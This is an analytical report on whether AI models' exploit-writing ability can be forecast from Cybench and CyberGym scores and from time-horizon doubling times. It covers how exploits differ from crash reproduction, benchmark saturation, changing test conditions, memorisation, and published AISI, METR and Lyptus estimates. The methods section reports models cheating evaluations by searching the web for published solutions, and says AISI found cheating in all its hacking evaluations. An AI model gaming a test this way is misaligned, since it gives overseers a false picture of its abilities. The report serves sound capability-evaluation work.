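# Can AI exploit-writing success be extrapolated from benchmark doubling times such as those for Cybench and CyberGym?

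## What the benchmarks test and what exploit writing requires

A vulnerability is a software flaw that could let someone make the software do what its owner forbids. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain forbidden access or control. A fairly small group of specialists used to write exploits, but large language models can now do some of this work when they have a command line and time to work. Researchers track their progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Two that AI developers often report are Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and CyberGym, a set of past vulnerabilities in open-source software. Several groups also summarise the growth of hacking ability as a doubling time in months. The question is whether such figures can predict how often a model will turn a real vulnerability into a working exploit.

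Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, essentially saturates Cybench and CyberGym, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its scores are so near the real maximum that the benchmarks can no longer separate it from a better model. The scores do not show how often it would write a working exploit for a given bug in a browser or in the kernel at the core of an operating system, let alone how often a model released a year later would. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the main defences off and two hours per bug, Mythos Preview exploited 38 of 185 bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and 12 of 193 in the Linux kernel.

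### Finding, reproducing and exploiting

Finding a vulnerability means searching code for a flaw that nobody has pointed out. Crash reproduction starts with a flaw that somebody has already described and requires building an input that triggers it. Exploitation starts with the crash and requires turning it into control of the target. Most tests require arbitrary code execution, which means running code of the attacker's choice on the target.

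Writing an exploit takes much more than triggering a crash. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a proof-of-concept, an input that triggers a flaw, "only indicates that a bug is reproducible or reachable". An exploit writer has to keep the program running through the error, turn the error into limited control over the program's memory, and extend that control in stages until they can run their own code. Each stage depends on how the program lays out its memory at that moment. Modern systems also have mitigations, which are built-in defences such as randomised memory addresses or a sandbox, to block these steps. Wang, Schiller and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks mainly require reasoning about source code, while exploitation requires exact reasoning about the program as it runs.

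A model can be much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Anthropic's researchers sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, had found, and all of them were genuine. But *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Opus 4.6 tried to write exploits for vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar gap on 41 vulnerabilities in V8. All the models they tested could trigger the bugs, but only Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution under the common test conditions.

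A success rate for exploit writing depends partly on the model and partly on which bugs the testers chose. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps cloud customers apart on shared hardware, but could not build a working exploit for it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, which Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard for anyone to exploit.

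Epoch AI divides the work into two categories rather than three, discovery and exploit development, and it counts both crashing a program and running code on it as exploit development. Its index of hacking ability therefore combines CyberGym with benchmarks that require full control. This is reasonable for ranking models but a drawback for forecasting exploit success, because better crash reproduction alone could raise the index. The abilities do help each other, though. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raises few false alarms when it looks for bugs partly because it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

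### Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, where teams solve hacking puzzles to retrieve a hidden string. HackTheBox supplied 17 of the tasks, SekaiCTF 12, Glacier 9 and HKCert 2. The model gets a description, some files and often the address of a server. It types commands into an isolated Linux machine, reads the output and tries again until it submits the string or runs out of turns. A program compares the string with the answer, and the standard mode gives no partial credit. In one sample task on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page, the model receives an encrypted message and some of the digits of the two prime numbers used to make the key, and has to work out the rest.

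Cybench appeals to forecasters mainly because it rates each task's difficulty in human time. The rating is the first solve time, which is how long the first human team to solve the task took during the competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and the tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. First solve time predicted difficulty well in the original tests of eight models. Between them, the models solved 8 of the 11 tasks with a first solve time of 11 minutes or less, and no model solved a task with a longer first solve time without hints.

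First solve times are less exact than they look. For the HackTheBox tasks, Zhang and colleagues used the shortest time from the start of the competition to a solve among the eight teams that had solved every puzzle. That time may include hours the team spent on other puzzles. For the two HKCert tasks, they inferred the time from announcements in a chat channel. A first solve time also isn't the same as one expert's working time, since several team members may have worked on a puzzle together.

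Cybench's mix of subjects matters more for exploit writing. Of its 40 tasks, sixteen are cryptography, eight web security, six reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), four forensics and four miscellaneous. Only two belong to the category that competitors call exploitation, which covers using a software flaw to run arbitrary code, and their first solve times were 42 and 75 minutes. A model could fail both and still score 95%. Many of the web and cryptography tasks also require the solver to use a flaw, but the flaw was planted, and the code is only a few files of tens to hundreds of lines. Every Cybench task also comes with a tested solution, so the solver can be sure that a way in exists, whereas a crash in a browser may not be exploitable.

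### CyberGym

CyberGym (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses real code instead of puzzles. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, including FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. The vulnerabilities come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs enormous numbers of random inputs and records the ones that cause errors. All of them are memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. The median project has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code.

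The benchmark has four levels, which differ in how much the model gets to know:

- At level 0 it receives only the unpatched code, with no word about the flaw.
- At level 1, the standard setting, it also receives a short description, with a median length of 24 words.
- Level 2 adds a record of where in the code the original crash happened.
- Level 3 adds the patch that fixed the flaw, and the repaired code.

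Comparing results at levels 0 and 1 gives a rough measure of how much harder it is to find a particular flaw than to reproduce one from a description. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, triggered 3.5% of the target flaws without a description (level 0) and about 9% with one (level 1).

At every level, the model has to produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the patched version, which shows that the crash comes from the right flaw. To detect the crash, the testers compile the program with sanitizers, checks that halt it at the first memory error. This makes scoring dependable, but it also stops the program where an exploit would have to begin. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues reused many of the same flaws for exploit tasks, they had to rebuild the programs without the sanitizers.

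CyberGym does not require an exploit. A model with a perfect score has shown that it can read a large codebase, locate a flaw from a sentence or two of description and write an input that triggers it, but it has not had to gain control of anything. Wang, Shi and colleagues list exploitation as future work and note that it would need finer ways of detecting success. Looser uses of the word "exploit" can hide this limit. For example, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which presents a successor benchmark of 920 vulnerabilities covering finding, triggering and patching, describes the triggering stage as generating inputs "to exploit those vulnerabilities".

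Some evidence suggests that CyberGym scores predict performance on other tasks. Wang, Shi and colleagues ran two models on the current versions of 431 projects. GPT-5, which scored higher on the benchmark, found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and GPT-4.1 found 7. The researchers concluded that the benchmark is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. But a comparison of two models is weak evidence, and this one relates reproducing crashes to finding flaws, not to writing exploits.

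CyberGym also lacks the human solve times that Cybench gives for its tasks. Wang, Shi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report, but anyone who wants to place CyberGym's 1,507 flaws on a scale of human hours has to estimate the time for each.

### Success rates, log-odds, horizons and doubling times

The success rate is the share of tasks a model solves, with one attempt per task unless the testers allow more. A model that solves 30 of Cybench's 40 tasks has a success rate of 75%, and each additional task solved adds 2.5 percentage points.

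Success rates are hard to extrapolate because they cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a rate of 60% cannot double. Log-odds have neither limit. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 1% becomes −4.6. On this scale, a model whose success rate at writing exploits rises from 1% to 10% improves as much as one whose rate rises from 50% to 92%, even though the first gain is only nine percentage points.

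The time horizon expresses ability in human working time. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted this curve to each model's successes and failures:

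log-odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is one half. For example, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection and the model is limited to 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) on each.

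A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the model works, and a model's chance of success can vary widely among two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average over such a group may be a poor guide to whether a model can exploit a particular kernel bug.

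The doubling time is how long a quantity, here nearly always the time horizon, takes to double along a fitted exponential curve. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated that the best models had a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on hacking tasks in early 2026 and that the doubling time since 2024 was 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. If that pace held, the horizon would reach six hours after 5.7 months and about 13 hours after a year.

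### From a doubling time to a forecast

A forecaster can convert thirteen hours into a probability of exploiting a browser bug only if five assumptions are true.

1. The scores have to be sound. They should come from the same tasks under the same limits, and the tasks should still be hard enough to tell the newest models apart.
2. The trend has to fit. An exponential curve through the best models' horizons should describe the data well, and should not hang on one or two models or on guesses about human time.
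3. The horizon has to convert into a success rate for a task of known length. On METR's software tasks, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that work which a model completes half the time today will reach 80% after two doublings, or 14 months at METR's seven-month pace. The same sum for an exploit requires an estimate of how long a human expert would need to write it.
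4. The ability has to transfer. Progress on puzzles and crashes must carry over, at a stable rate, to gaining control of software whose defences are on.
5. The trend has to persist until the date of the forecast. AISI attaches a warning to its own curve, which it calls "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

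## How fast Cybench and CyberGym scores rose

In August 2024 the best score on Cybench was 17.5%, which Zhang and colleagues obtained with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 12.5% and Claude 3 Opus 10%. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it. CyberGym scores rose faster, from 11.9% in mid-2025 to 83.1% less than a year later. Fitting a curve to these scores makes sense only if they all measure the same thing, but the task set, the number of attempts and the spending limits changed over time for both benchmarks.

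### Cybench

Most of the later Cybench scores come from Anthropic. In *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Anthropic left out three of the 40 tasks because they were difficult to run, and allowed ten attempts at each of the other 37. For the Mythos Preview system card, its report on the new model's abilities and risks, it used 35 tasks and gave the average success rate of a single attempt. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Kassianik, Nelson and Singer ran 39 tasks on models from several developers and stopped any attempt once it had cost $2.10.

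| Model | Published | Score | Attempts per task | Harness | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | August 2024 | 17.5% | 1 | Cybench's own, 40 tasks | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 2025 | 35.9% | 10 | Anthropic's, 37 tasks | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 76.5% | 10 | Anthropic's, 37 tasks | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | April 2026 | 89% | 1 (mean of 30) | Anthropic's, 35 tasks | Anthropic |
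| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% | 1 (mean of 30) | Anthropic's, 35 tasks | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 100% | 1 (mean of 30) | Anthropic's, 35 tasks | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | 1 (mean of 10) | Anthropic's, 35 tasks | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 94.1% | 1 (mean of 3) | Inspect, 39 tasks, $2.10 limit | Kassianik and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 76.2% | 1 (mean of 3) | Inspect, 39 tasks, $2.10 limit | Kassianik and colleagues |

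Claude Opus 4.8 scored 24 points lower than the older Opus 4.6. The spending limit probably explains much of the gap. When Kassianik and colleagues rescored an earlier Opus 4.8 run, counting only successes that had cost $0.80 or less, its score fell from 74.4% to 55.6%.

Refusals distort the scores even more. GPT-5.6 Sol first scored 9.4%, refusing in 106 of 117 attempts. It scored 87.2% after OpenAI verified the testers' account, although other conditions may also have changed between the runs. Claude Fable 5 refused every time and scored zero. A trend fitted to scores like these would partly reflect the developers' safety settings.

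Anthropic's series avoids most of these problems, but it has reached the top of the scale. Opus 4.6 already scored 100%, so the benchmark could not show any improvement in Mythos Preview. A perfect score also has no finite log-odds. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its attempts, which is compatible with any failure rate below about 1%, or any log-odds above roughly 4.7. Anthropic also warns that its newer figures may not match older ones, because it found grading errors that had marked correct answers as wrong. Some of the apparent rise since 2025 may therefore come from more accurate grading.

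### A doubling that cannot repeat

Given ten attempts per task, Sonnet 3.7 solved 35.9% of Cybench tasks and Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%. Anthropic wrote that it had "doubled this success rate in just the past six months". The rate did double, rising by a factor of 2.13, but this took at least seven months, since Sonnet 3.7 came out in February 2025 and Anthropic's post is dated 3 October.

One more doubling would take the score to 153%, above the 100% maximum. The earlier scores don't reveal this limit, because an exponential curve fits well as a score doubles twice, from 17.5% to 70%.

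In log-odds, the same improvement is a gain of 1.76, from −0.58 to +1.18. A second gain of that size would bring the score to about 95%, which is possible but turned out to be too low. Six months after the post, Anthropic reported 100% for two models with a single attempt per task, on a slightly smaller task set and with corrected grading. Using log-odds avoids an impossible forecast, but it doesn't make the pace of improvement constant.

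The 76.5% score also depends on allowing ten attempts. A task counts as solved if any of the ten succeeds, so a task that a model solves one time in ten has a 65% chance of counting. TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense*, a page that tracks dangerous capabilities, gives the same Sonnet 4.5 a Cybench score of 55%. That figure comes from the public leaderboard, which credits single attempts. A chart that plots the 17.5% from 2024 alongside the 76.5% from 2025 would therefore mix two different quantities.

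### CyberGym

Wang and colleagues, who built CyberGym, ran the first models in OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents, with at most 100 steps per task. They switched off extended reasoning ("thinking") for most models to save money. Later scores come mainly from the models' developers.

| Model | Date | Score | Attempts per task | Harness | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | June 2025 | 11.9% | 1 | OpenHands, 100 steps, no thinking | Wang and colleagues |
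| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 17.9% | 1 | OpenHands, 100 steps, no thinking | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 22.0% | 1 | OpenHands, 100 steps, high reasoning, 300 tasks | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 28.9% | 1 | $2 limit per task | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 66.7% | 30 | no $2 limit | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | April 2026 | 51% | 1 | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
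| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 67%, later about 74% | 1 | Anthropic's | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 83.1% | 1 | Anthropic's | Anthropic |

CyberGym scores have barely moved since. Lushbinary's *GPT-5.5-Cyber vs Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures of 22 June 2026 as 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security work. A selection from the August leaderboard by the security company TrendAI (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5%. Anthropic then retired the benchmark because of saturation, according to its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

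The steep part of the history, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, looks like this in odds:

- At 11.9%, the odds of success are 0.119/0.881, or 0.135, and the log-odds are −2.0.
- At 83.1%, the odds are 0.831/0.169, or 4.9, and the log-odds are +1.6.

The odds therefore rose about 36-fold, or slightly more than five doublings. This took 14 months from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or 2.7 months per doubling. Counted from CyberGym's publication in June 2025, it took ten months, or less than two months per doubling. Neither figure is comparable to a doubling time for time horizons, such as the 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, because the odds don't directly measure how long a task the model can handle.

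### How much of the rise came from the test conditions

The starting point and the end point of the 36-fold rise come from different testers with different rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 100 steps, no thinking and a budget of roughly $2 a task. Mythos Preview ran in Anthropic's own set-up, where it had a tool that let it reason between steps, and Anthropic's description of the test mentions no step or spending limit. The intermediate scores make it possible to estimate how much this matters, by splitting the rise at the points where the conditions changed:

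- From Claude 3.7 Sonnet (11.9%) to Sonnet 4.5 (28.9%), both at roughly $2 a task, the odds rose 3.0-fold.
- From Sonnet 4.5 (28.9%) to Opus 4.5 (51%), where the model and the conditions changed together, they rose 2.6-fold.
- From Opus 4.5 (51%) to Mythos Preview (83.1%), both in Anthropic's set-up, they rose 4.7-fold.

If Opus 4.5 was at least as capable as Sonnet 4.5, the looser conditions explain at most the 2.6-fold rise in the middle. If they explain all of it, better models account for the remaining 14-fold rise, and the odds doubled every 3.7 months instead of every 2.7.

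This estimate is oversimplified because some models benefit more than others from looser conditions. On a random subset of 300 tasks, Wang and colleagues found that turning on thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 14.3% to 17.3%. Switching GPT-5 from minimal to high reasoning raised its score from 7.7% to 22.0%, a 3.4-fold gain in odds. If newer models generally make better use of looser conditions, part of the 4.7-fold gain depends on those conditions, and a test with a $2 limit would have shown a slower rise.

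The choice of harness software seems to matter less than the limits, at least for older models. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four harnesses at about the same average cost, and the scores ranged only from 7.2% to 9.4%. But the four runs solved rather different tasks, and together they solved 18.4%. Repeated attempts also raise scores. When Anthropic lifted the $2 limit and allowed Sonnet 4.5 thirty attempts, at about $45 a task, the model's score more than doubled, from 28.9% to 66.7%.

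Even within Anthropic's own series, the score for Opus 4.6 changed from 67%, reported in early April 2026, to about 74% when the company released Opus 4.7. The revision raised Opus 4.6's score by about seven points, while the newer model scored less than a point lower, at 73.1%. The revision also makes the last jump smaller. Mythos Preview's odds of success were 2.4 times those of Opus 4.6 on the old figure and 1.7 times on the new one, assuming the revised conditions would not have raised Mythos Preview's score too.

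Even so, models became much better at reproducing crashes between early 2025 and April 2026. A 14-fold rise in odds is still very large. But the change of conditions makes any doubling time calculated from the two end points unreliable, since a plausible correction alters it by a third.

### Flawed tasks and the real maximum

If the odds had kept doubling every 2.7 months after April 2026, the leading models would have scored about 93% on CyberGym in August. GPT-5.6 Sol's 84.5% is well short of that. The shortfall is more likely because the benchmark was running out of tasks that could still show progress than because progress slowed. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview far ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, yet their CyberGym scores differ by barely a point.

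Epoch AI judged that about 5% of CyberGym's task descriptions, or roughly 75 of 1,507, are too vague to identify the intended flaw. It therefore treats 95% as the maximum score when it combines benchmarks. This is consistent with a check by Wang and colleagues, who had used GPT-4.1 to discard uninformative descriptions. When people inspected 300 of the remaining tasks, they found that the filter had 96% precision.

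Epoch AI suspects that the practical maximum is lower still. The instructions do not make it very clear that the model must trigger the described flaw and no other. Leading models produce a crash of some kind in more than 95% of tasks, so many of the remaining failures may come from triggering the wrong bug. In those cases the model did not follow the task, but the failure is little evidence of whether it could have reproduced the right bug.

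*Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, lists further sources of false failures, including built-in harness limits, mismatched crash reports, and contradictions between a task's description, patch and reference answer. It concludes that the difference between scores of 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better security skills.

TrendAI's selection of results lists five systems that score between 90.8% and 93.2%, built by Microsoft, Fudan University and others, and puts its own system at 97.0%. According to TrendAI, the competitors near the top all use the same frontier models and differ only in the engineering around them. TrendAI sells such engineering, so it has a reason to say this, but its system's lead of about 12 points over the best single model on the list gives the claim some support.

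A score of 97% is higher than the 95% maximum that Epoch AI assumes. The two can be reconciled because a task with a vague description can still be solved by luck, and repeated trials make that more likely. On the CyberGym leaderboard, Wang and colleagues list the number of trials for each entry and count a task as solved if any trial succeeds. So 95% is better understood as the point above which extra successes carry little information.

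Log-odds are very sensitive to the assumed maximum score once scores come near it, which is a problem for extrapolation. Mythos Preview's 83.1% corresponds to log-odds of 1.6 if every task is solvable. If the true maximum is 95%, the model solved 87.5% of the solvable tasks, and the log-odds are 1.9. If the maximum is 90%, they are 2.5. Going from 1.6 to 2.5 more than doubles the odds, and the change comes entirely from a guess about how many tasks are unsolvable. At a score of 11.9%, the same guess hardly affects the log-odds. A forecaster can therefore measure the early part of the curve fairly well but the recent part badly, and a forecast has to start from the recent part.

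### Memorised solutions

Scores could also be rising because models have trained on the answers. Both benchmarks are public, and the Cybench release includes the code and the details of every run, so later models may have trained on worked attempts at the tasks. If newer models have trained on more of this material, scores have risen faster than ability.

To test directly whether models relied on memory in CyberGym, Wang and colleagues split the vulnerabilities into those made public before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the later ones.

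| Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Only GPT-4.1 shows a drop, with a p-value of 0.11 or 0.13 depending on the test. But the later groups are small. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11 successes in 88 tasks give a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the test could have missed a substantial effect.

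The larger weakness is that the test covers only low-scoring models. CyberGym's newest vulnerability became public on 21 April 2025. A model whose training data runs past that date has no unseen tasks left, so nobody can repeat the comparison for it. The test therefore provides its best evidence against memorisation for models that scored around 10%, and none for models that score above 80%.

Results from another security benchmark suggest the worry is reasonable. Kassianik and colleagues gave models the questions from Boss of the SOC, an old public exercise in investigating break-ins from security logs, but withheld the logs and all tools. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%, while GPT-5.6 Luna earned 13.1%, so the effect varies a lot between models. The questions ask for facts about one incident, which are easier to remember than an input that has to crash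 a particular build of a program. Cybench is closer to Boss of the SOC in this respect because the answer to each task is a short string, but Kassianik and colleagues did not run this test on it.

Memorisation cannot explain most of the improvement, though. Mythos Preview found flaws that nobody had reported, including the 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, so the answers could not have been in its training data. Models also do well on other collections of bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% on CyberGym and 76.3% on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests finding and patching security bugs. The tasks differ too much to estimate leakage from the eight-point gap, but a model that had merely memorised CyberGym's answers would have done far worse on CyberBench.

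## How doubling times for hacking ability are calculated

Most groups that publish a doubling time for hacking ability fit it to time horizons because benchmark scores are a poor basis for a forecast. A time horizon has no upper limit, so a curve fitted to successive models' horizons can keep rising without reaching an impossible value.

### The method step by step

METR developed the method for software engineering, and the hacking studies copied it with few changes. Evaluators first collect tasks of very different lengths and work out how long a skilled person needs for each one, ideally by timing professionals as they do it. METR did this for its updated task collection, Time Horizon 1.1, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an analysis of what drives AI progress. But paying several security experts to spend a day each on the same exploit is expensive,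 so hacking studies usually time people on some tasks and rely on estimates for the rest.

The evaluators then run every model on the tasks, ideally several times each, with the same tools and limits, and record successes and failures. They also have to catch cheating, because a model that looks up the answer gets credit for a task it could not do. In an early hacking study, the software engineer Sean Peters repeatedly caught models searching the web for published solutions and had to restrict their network access. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

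Next, the evaluators fit a curve of each model's success against the logarithm of human time and read the model's horizon from the curve. Peters traces the technique to item response theory, which exam designers use to put students' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. METR's idea was to measure difficulty by human time.

This step only works if the model fails often enough. If it solves even the longest tasks every time, the data don't determine where the curve falls, so the horizon could be anywhere above the length of the longest task.

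Finally, the evaluators take the models that were the best at the time of their release, plot their horizons on a logarithmic scale against release date, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. If the line passes through 10 minutes in one January and 40 minutes the next, the horizon has doubled twice in 12 months, so the doubling time is six months. Individual models can lie well above or below the line.

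The method assumes that multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's software data (228 tasks and 26 models) by fitting a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but elsewhere rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

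If hacking tasks behave in the same way, part of the recent growth in time horizons required little improvement in ability. The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes covers almost four doublings, and hacking horizons were still inside it in 2025. Peters put the best models of mid-2025 at 6 minutes, and AISI's 80% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. If ability improved steadily, horizons would grow quickly through that stretch and more slowly after it. The hacking data show no such slowdown so far, but a curve fitted mainly to models inside the flat stretch could still be too steep.

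### The published estimates

Peters (2025) made the first of these estimates for hacking in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, asking whether the trend METR had found in software also held for attacks. AISI has made two estimates with its own tasks and, for comparison, calculated a doubling time from METR's software results. Lyptus Research published two estimates in 2026, one for all models since 2019 and one for those since 2024. The last column of the table gives the growth each doubling time implies if it holds for two years.

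| Estimate | Date | Models since | Success level | Doubling time | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | mid-2025 | 2019 | 50% | about 5 months | 28-fold |
| AISI, first estimate | November 2025 | not given | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 8-fold |
| AISI, second estimate | February 2026 | late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 34-fold |
| Lyptus Research, long trend | 2026 | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 5.5-fold |
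| Lyptus Research, recent trend | 2026 | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 19-fold |
| AISI, from METR's software data | May 2026 | late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 52-fold |

The three doubling times calculated from data starting in 2024 are similar, between 4.2 and 5.7 months, even though they come from different task collections, so the fast growth is probably not an accident of one set of tasks. But they largely cover the same few model families, so a burst of strong releases would shorten all three.

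### Peters and Lyptus Research

Peters used 552 tasks from five collections. Two of these, with 362 tasks in total, test short terminal commands that an expert types in seconds or a few minutes. The other three contain capture-the-flag puzzles, and those in Cybench are among the hardest. Each model had one attempt per task. On the puzzles, it could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times, depending on the collection.

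Peters presented the result as a rough research note and acknowledged its weaknesses. Only Cybench had human times from real competitions. Peters estimated the times for most other tasks with help from an AI model, relying on it more for harder tasks. The trend line is based on seven models. The oldest two, GPT-2 and GPT-3, never attempted the puzzles, and Peters gave them zero. OpenAI's small o4-mini model had the longest horizon, probably by luck, but the trend excludes it because Peters had classed larger models as the state of the art.

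The fitted line explains 94% of the variation in the horizons (on a logarithmic scale), but most rising lines would fit well with seven models over more than five years of enormous growth. The early end of the line is also hard to take literally. If the horizon doubled every five months from GPT-2 in November 2019 to reach 6 minutes in June 2025, it started at about 0.03 seconds, while the shortest task in the study takes a person half a second.

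GPT-2's horizon in Lyptus's study is 30 seconds, according to The Decoder, roughly a thousand times longer than in the other study. This largely explains why two studies that both began with GPT-2 arrived at doubling times of 5 months and 9.8 months. The difference is mostly in how good a 2019 model was at hacking, which matters for a 2027 forecast mainly because it changes the slope of the fitted line.

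The Lyptus study follows a plan that Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, set out with a colleague, Jack Payne. All the longer tasks in Peters's first study were competition puzzles, so Peters and Payne wanted to add real vulnerabilities from CyberGym and from CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known flaws in web applications. They also planned several runs per task and time estimates from a paid professional. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, lists seven benchmarks for the finished study, Peters's original five and the two additions. Ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the human times for the study's 291 tasks.

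On this new basis, GPT-5.3 Codex reached a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 3.2 hours. Both are above the long trend and the recent one, so the 5.7-month line was already too low for the newest models when Lyptus published it.

It would be a mistake to calculate a doubling time across the two studies. The tasks, the human times and the limits on the models all changed between them, and each change can shift every horizon by a large factor. A doubling time is meaningful only within one study, where such shifts affect all the models about equally. Across the two studies, the horizon rises 32-fold, from 6 minutes in June 2025 to 3.2 hours in February 2026. That is five doublings in eight months, or one every 1.6 months, which is far faster than either study found.

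A model's token budget can shift its horizon just as much. Lyptus gave each model two million tokens per task. When it gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million, the horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, which would take about ten months at the 5.7-month pace. The Lyptus researchers take this as a sign that they are still underestimating how fast models improve.

A bigger budget shortens the doubling time only if new models gain more from it than old ones. If every model's horizon grew 3.4-fold, the trend line would move up but its slope, and so the doubling time, would stay the same. AISI finds that recent models benefit more from higher token limits, which supports Lyptus's reading, though a jump in one model's horizon can't establish that reading.

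The 10.5-hour figure is itself uncertain. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an online summary of the study, Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. The model would have solved some of those on a second try even with the old budget, so part of the gain is luck. The longest task the summary lists takes an expert 6.8 hours. If the model attempted nothing longer, the 10.5-hour horizon is an extrapolation, and its value depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

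In the same summary, CyberGym's tasks take an expert between just under three hours and 6.5 hours, which is consistent with the estimate of about five hours that Wang and colleagues cite. Crash reproduction therefore makes up a good part of the longer tasks on the Lyptus scale, so a three-hour horizon on this scale reflects a mixture of puzzles, web exploits and crash reproduction.

### AISI's estimates

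AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a suite of 96 tasks that AISI keeps for its own testing. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, the lowest for people with a technical background but little security knowledge and the highest for specialists with at least ten years' experience. They cover vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering, web security and cryptography. AISI uses 70 of the tasks for comparisons over time, and only eight of these are at the highest level.

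Human experts were timed on a little over a third of the tasks, and AISI used expert estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon but more useful for judging whether a tool is dependable. Each attempt ends at 2.5 million tokens. AISI knows this limit understates what the models can do, but keeps it so that old and new models face the same conditions, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated.

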